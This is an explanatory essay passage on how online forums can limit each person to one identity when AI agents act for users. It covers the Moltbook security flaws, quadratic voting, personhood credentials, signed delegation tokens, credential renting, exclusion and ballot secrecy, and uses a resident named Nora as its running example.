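The link between an agent and its owner was weak in other ways. The site set no limit on registrations, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. It did not check that an "agent" was AI, so a person could post as one with an ordinary web request. The database also exposed every agent's secret key, which would have let a stranger post in that agent's name. Until Moltbook closed the last hole on 1 February, an owner could plausibly have blamed any post on an intruder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as large-scale impersonation and identities that nobody could be sure of.

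Wiz sells security services and benefits from dramatic findings, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw. Gal Nagli of Wiz called Moltbook "largely humans operating fleets of bots" in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026).

Moltbook's karma had few consequences. If Nora's city let agents comment on its rental rule through a similar sign-up page, the city would need to know that each agent represented a person who had authorised the comment and had not already sent one.

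### Why an open forum cannot count people by itself

In a forum that anyone can join, participants see only messages, and one computer using two names can look exactly like two computers. Without a central authority, participants can tell the difference only if they all have roughly equal resources and coordinate closely, conditions that Douceur called unrealistic in 2002.

A platform could require each newcomer to complete a task that uses a scarce resource, such as an hour of computing. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could then register about ρ identities. Everyone must do the task at the same time, because otherwise the attacker could reuse one machine for task after task and register as many identities as he likes.

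Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. But if only three members need to vouch, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

A forum therefore has to either trust someone to issue identities or require money or effort for each one. Charging money suits a market, where people with more money already have more influence, but in a poll it would let a rich attacker buy more identities than a poor citizen could. Websites long relied on CAPTCHAs, which take a little human effort, but *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI can now solve them. Even before that, bots could send the puzzles to people who solved them for a fraction of a cent each.

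### What extra accounts buy under quadratic voting

Charging money does not protect every kind of vote. Under quadratic voting, each participant has a budget of credits, and v votes on one question cost v² credits. People can show that they care strongly about a question by casting more votes on it, but the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to rank spending bills.

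Suppose Nora has 100 credits and divides them among several accounts:

| Accounts | Credits in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In general, splitting C credits evenly among k accounts yields √(kC) votes. Unlike a shareholder who splits her shares among accounts, Nora gains votes without spending more credits. If the forum gives every new account 100 credits, a hundred accounts can cast 1,000 votes. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to limit each person to one account, even if people have to buy their credits.

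### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government, a nonprofit or a company, should give each person one credential. They rely on two things that AI cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world, and break modern cryptography. If Nora's city accepted such credentials, the process could work like this:

1. **Enrolment.** Nora shows the issuer that she is a person who has not enrolled before. The issuer might check her passport, scan her eyes or ask people who know her. Relying on acquaintances is the weakest method, because someone with two separate circles of friends could enrol twice.
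2. **Keys.** Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list and does not need to record whose it is.
3. **Proof.** When Nora opens the city's docket, her phone proves that she holds the secret key to some entry on the list, without revealing which one.
4. **Pseudonym.** Her phone also calculates a code that will stand for her in this docket.
5. **Refusal.** The docket stores the code. If Nora tries to enter again, her phone produces the same code and the docket turns her away.

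The code comes from a function F:

pseudonym = F(secret key, forum)

F always gives the same result for the same key and forum, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. Nora might appear as 7f3a in the docket's records and as c91e in the pollster's. Even pooling both sets of records with the issuer's would not show that the two codes belong to the same person.

This does more than the human check in the federal comment bill, which the same person could pass every time. But the definition limits a person to one credential per *issuer*, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist. A forum that accepts credentials from three issuers may therefore let one person in three times.

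Credentials also have to expire or require regular checks, so that a thief cannot use a stolen one forever. If the issuer keeps no record of which key is Nora's, it will struggle to cancel the right one when she loses her phone. A short lifetime reduces the damage a thief can do, but Nora has to renew her credential more often.

### Giving the agent a signed permission

The credential shows that a person is behind the visit, but the docket also needs evidence that she gave the agent permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technology that lets someone give an app access to her calendar. The system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third, which the user signs, authorises the agent. This delegation token can list what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a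 forum can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

In the basic version, the user's token comes from an ordinary login service, which knows who she is. South and colleagues suggest that forums could use a personhood credential instead. (South also co-wrote the paper on those credentials.) Nora's phone might then sign a permission under her docket pseudonym:

*7f3a allows agent 12 to file one comment on the rental rule before 5 p.m. on Friday.*

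The docket would check Nora's proof of personhood, the signature, the deadline, and whether 7f3a had already filed. If she ran fifty copies of her agent, they would all appear as 7f3a and only one could comment.

Fifty copies could also arrive at the same instant, before the docket had recorded any of them. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by setting aside part of the user's allowance before issuing a single-use permission. Bucci and Lu note that a user may also withdraw a permission just as the agent is acting, so a forum needs a rule on whether that act still counts.

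Nora would probably state her limits in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too imprecise to enforce on its own. They would have an AI model turn her words into fixed rules for her to approve, much as Public does with trading plans. They leave how reliably a model can do this to future work. No signature can guarantee that the rules match what she meant.

### What was in use by late 2026

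The best-known system is World, formerly Worldcoin, whose co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI. It verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. *Personhood credentials* has three lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, but the paper says it does not endorse World or any other system.

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, as Snow reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (2026). AgentKit began as a beta for developers and worked with Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment system for agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. In April World upgraded its protocol and moved to make it open source so that any app could use it, as Axios reports in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into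 mainstream services* (2026).

World has also extended AgentKit to individuals, who can connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), published on 19 October, describes a set of anti-fraud tools for banks that includes agent verification.

Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, says it uses AgentKit to reserve some browsers for agents with a verified human behind them. A person has an Orb scan and registers a crypto wallet in a record called AgentBook. An agent that uses the wallet can then open the reserved browsers. This doesn't reveal the person's name, but if Nora's agent used one wallet on two sites, the sites could compare the wallet's address and learn that they were dealing with the same person. The separate pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues propose would prevent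 that.

*Provable Authority* lists similar products for payments. Google's protocol records the user's approval in a signed document tied to a particular purchase, OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for agents at checkout, and Visa's system identifies agents to merchants. These products help a shop confirm that an order is genuine. They don't need to limit each person to one agent, because a shop is willing to sell to one customer through fifty agents.

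Technical standards are less advanced than the products. *Toward Web 4.0* counts 13 standards for the Ethereum blockchain that deal directly with AI agents, only 2 of which were final. World's tools are available, but their use in browsing and banking is little evidence of how they would perform in a contested vote, where an attacker could gain far more by defeating them.

### Unique but unidentified

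Suppose Nora's agent falsely tells the city that a neighbour runs an illegal hostel, and the neighbour wants to sue. The city can tell him that the comment came from 7f3a, a real person who has commented only once. Neither the city nor the issuer can tell him who she is.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding people liable for their agents depends on being able to identify those people, "which a [personhood credential] alone does not achieve". A forum can still suspend the pseudonym. Nora could not escape the suspension by opening a new account, as a banned survey panellist might, but it is a mild penalty for someone who wanted to make only one false statement.

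The city also has to decide what counts as a forum when it calculates pseudonyms. If every docket is a separate forum, nobody can connect Nora's comment on rentals with her comment on parking last year, but a ban from one docket has no effect on the next. If the whole website is one forum, a ban carries over to later dockets, but the city gradually builds a file on 7f3a that might reveal who she is.

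Uniqueness and accountability can each exist without the other:

| System | Is each person limited to one entry? | Can the forum find the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook in January 2026 | No | Not reliably |
| A site that checks names but allows several accounts | No | Yes |
| A docket that accepts one issuer's personhood credentials | Yes | No |
| Kalshi | Yes | Yes |

Requiring real names is the most direct way to add accountability, but names help the neighbour only if someone has checked them. They also expose honest people to retaliation, so a tenant might not criticise her landlord under her own name. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

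A sealed identity is a compromise. At enrolment, the system would encrypt Nora's real name so that, for example, any three of five trustees could decrypt it. The docket would store the encrypted name beside her pseudonym, and the trustees would decrypt it only on a court's order. The neighbour could then sue her, but a thief who broke into the docket would not learn her name. However, trustees who can identify someone accused of defamation could also be ordered to identify a dissident if a government controls the courts. A sealed identity also does not meet Adler and colleagues' definition of a personhood credential, under which nobody should be able to trace a user even if issuers and forums work together.

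Deposits don't require names. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes committing money in advance as security for an agent's actions. If Nora's agent broke a rule, she would lose some of the deposit and the victim might receive compensation. This works best for violations that are easy to prove, such as exceeding a spending limit. Someone would still have to hear evidence in a dispute over whether the hostel exists, and the neighbour's losses could be larger than the deposit.

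Refundable deposits are also a weaker barrier to Sybil attacks than they seem. At $50 each, a thousand identities would require $50,000 in deposits, but an attacker who isn't caught gets it all back. At 5% interest, tying up the money for a month costs him about $208. Meanwhile, a single $50 deposit could keep a poor resident from commenting at all.

### The price of 5,001 rented credentials

Even a perfect credential proves only that its holder is a person, and people can sell their votes. Suppose a city holds an online vote in which each credential counts once, and one side is winning by 5,000 votes. An attacker on the losing side offers to rent other people's credentials.

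A credential from someone who was not going to vote gains him one vote. One from an opponent is worth two, because it also takes a vote from the other side, and one from a supporter is worth nothing. Suppose voters are split about evenly and he cannot choose whom he rents from. If t is the turnout, the average gain from each credential is

(1 − t) × 1 + (t/2) × 2 + (t/2) × 0 = 1

so he needs about 5,001 credentials to win, whatever the turnout. If he could rent only from opponents, he would need 2,501.

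| Rent for one credential | Cost of 5,001 | Cost of 2,501, all from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25,005 | $12,505 |
| $20 | $100,020 | $50,020 |
| $100 | $500,100 | $250,100 |

These rents are assumptions. For comparison, the internet providers' campaign against net neutrality spent about 49 cents on each fake comment. At a rent of $20, each false voice would cost about forty times as much. That might be enough to protect a vote on short-term rentals, but not one on whether a developer could build a $50 million hotel.

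Adler and colleagues argue that limiting credentials would keep their price high, since buyers compete for a small supply and a person with only one credential has more to lose by giving it away. Signed delegation weakens this argument. Instead of handing over her secret key, Nora could sign a permission for the buyer's agent to cast one vote and keep control of everything else. If she had not planned to vote, almost any payment would leave her better off, and the forum would receive only a valid permission.

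The forum could require a face or fingerprint check for every vote. That would stop someone from voting with a stolen phone, but Nora could still pass the check and vote as the buyer wanted. The checks would also remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

The better protection is that the attacker now needs thousands of accomplices. If each of the 5,001 sellers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody does is

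0.999^5,001 ≈ 0.7%

so the city would almost certainly hear about it. A report might not identify a buyer who paid anonymously, but it could justify an investigation or a new vote. Someone running 5,001 fake accounts alone has no accomplices who could report him.

### People without a credential

A forum that requires a credential shuts out anyone who cannot get one. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may have lost their papers, and older people may give up on a complicated app.

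Exclusion can distort a result just as Sybils can. Suppose 40% of a city's residents rent their homes, and 70% of renters support a housing rule, compared with 40% of owners. Overall support is 52%. If 80% of renters and 95% of owners have credentials and everyone who has one votes, support falls to

(0.32 × 0.70 + 0.57 × 0.40) / 0.89 ≈ 50.8%

The lead shrinks from 4 points to about 1.6, although nobody has cheated. A pollster could correct for this by giving renters' answers more weight, but in a vote the missing people do not count.

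Adler and colleagues suggest a fallback for people who lose access, and several issuers with different enrolment methods so that someone without a passport could still enrol. An office where residents can enrol in person would also help. A forum could make the credential optional, as long as officials read comments without one just as carefully. This would work for a docket where officials weigh reasons, but not for a vote by headcount, because an attacker would use the unverified route.

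### Issuers with too much power

A forum that relies on an issuer gives that issuer power over who can speak. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist. Worldcoin announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups. If an issuer of that size added 5,001 false entries to its list, they would make up less than one entry in a thousand, and the issuer would pay no rent for them. They would be hard to find because the system's privacy prevents outsiders from telling whose key is whose.

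Audits of the enrolment process could deter this. Adler and colleagues also want people to have a choice of issuers, so that no single issuer can exclude them, but that choice makes it harder to limit each person to one vote. If 10,000 people take part and 500 of them each vote with credentials from three issuers, the forum will count 1,000 extra votes. Those could decide a close vote, although one person with unlimited accounts could cast far more.

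A forum can reduce the overlap by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether another issuer has already accepted a person's card, though people who chose one issuer to avoid another might object.

### Surveillance outside the credential

The cryptography hides the connection between Nora's pseudonyms, but websites can still link them by recognising her browser or internet address. An agent adds another risk because it may draw on the same notes about Nora wherever it acts for her. If it tells both the pollster and the city about the same quarrel with her landlord, anyone who reads both answers can guess that 7f3a and c91e are one person.

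A dishonest website could also ask users to upload a passport photo to "renew" their credential, although the real system would never require them to give one to a website. Adler and colleagues recommend standard procedures so that users can recognise such a request as fraudulent. The issuer's records are another concern, particularly if they include biometric data. Several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions.

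Supporters can reasonably reply that the alternative may be worse. If forums can no longer tell people from software, many will ask for a government ID and keep a copy. A person might rather show a passport once to an issuer than show it to every site she uses. This argument is weaker for sites that would otherwise not ask for identification.

### When an agent's log becomes a receipt

An agent's log can undo the protection against bribery that a secret ballot provides.

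Suppose a forum publishes every encrypted ballot so that people can check the count. Nora's agent combines her vote with a random number r before encrypting it, so that nobody can discover her choice by encrypting "yes" and looking for a match:

ballot = E(vote, r)

If the log contains r, Nora can sell it. The buyer calculates E("yes", r) and finds the same ballot on the public list, which proves that she voted yes. Telling agents to delete r would not prevent this, because a buyer could pay her to use an agent that keeps it.

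One defence is for the forum's servers to scramble each ballot again before publishing it, so that r no longer produces a match. Another is to let people vote more than once and count only the last ballot, as Estonia does in its online elections. The buyer then cannot be sure that the log he bought is for the ballot that counted. But an agent working for the buyer could wait and vote in the final second. The forum could therefore let a ballot that Nora casts herself override any ballot from an agent, even a later one. To tell the two kinds of ballot apart, the forum would need something like a fingerprint check on her phone.

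The same problem arises with the private ballots in Buterin's proposal for DAOs, and it is hard to reconcile with the usual advice on accountability. Bucci and Lu want records that prevent a principal from credibly denying what was done under her authority. Such a record would help after a disputed trade or a false comment, but in a secret ballot Nora has to be able to deny how she voted, even to an employer who demands to see the record. If her agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also hold a copy of the record that she cannot delete.

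The forum could record that an agent voted on Nora's behalf with valid permission, but leave out its choice. She could check the choice on her phone, but she could easily fake that screen, so it would convince nobody else. An auditor could then confirm that the agent had been allowed to vote, but Nora could not prove it if the agent had voted the wrong way.
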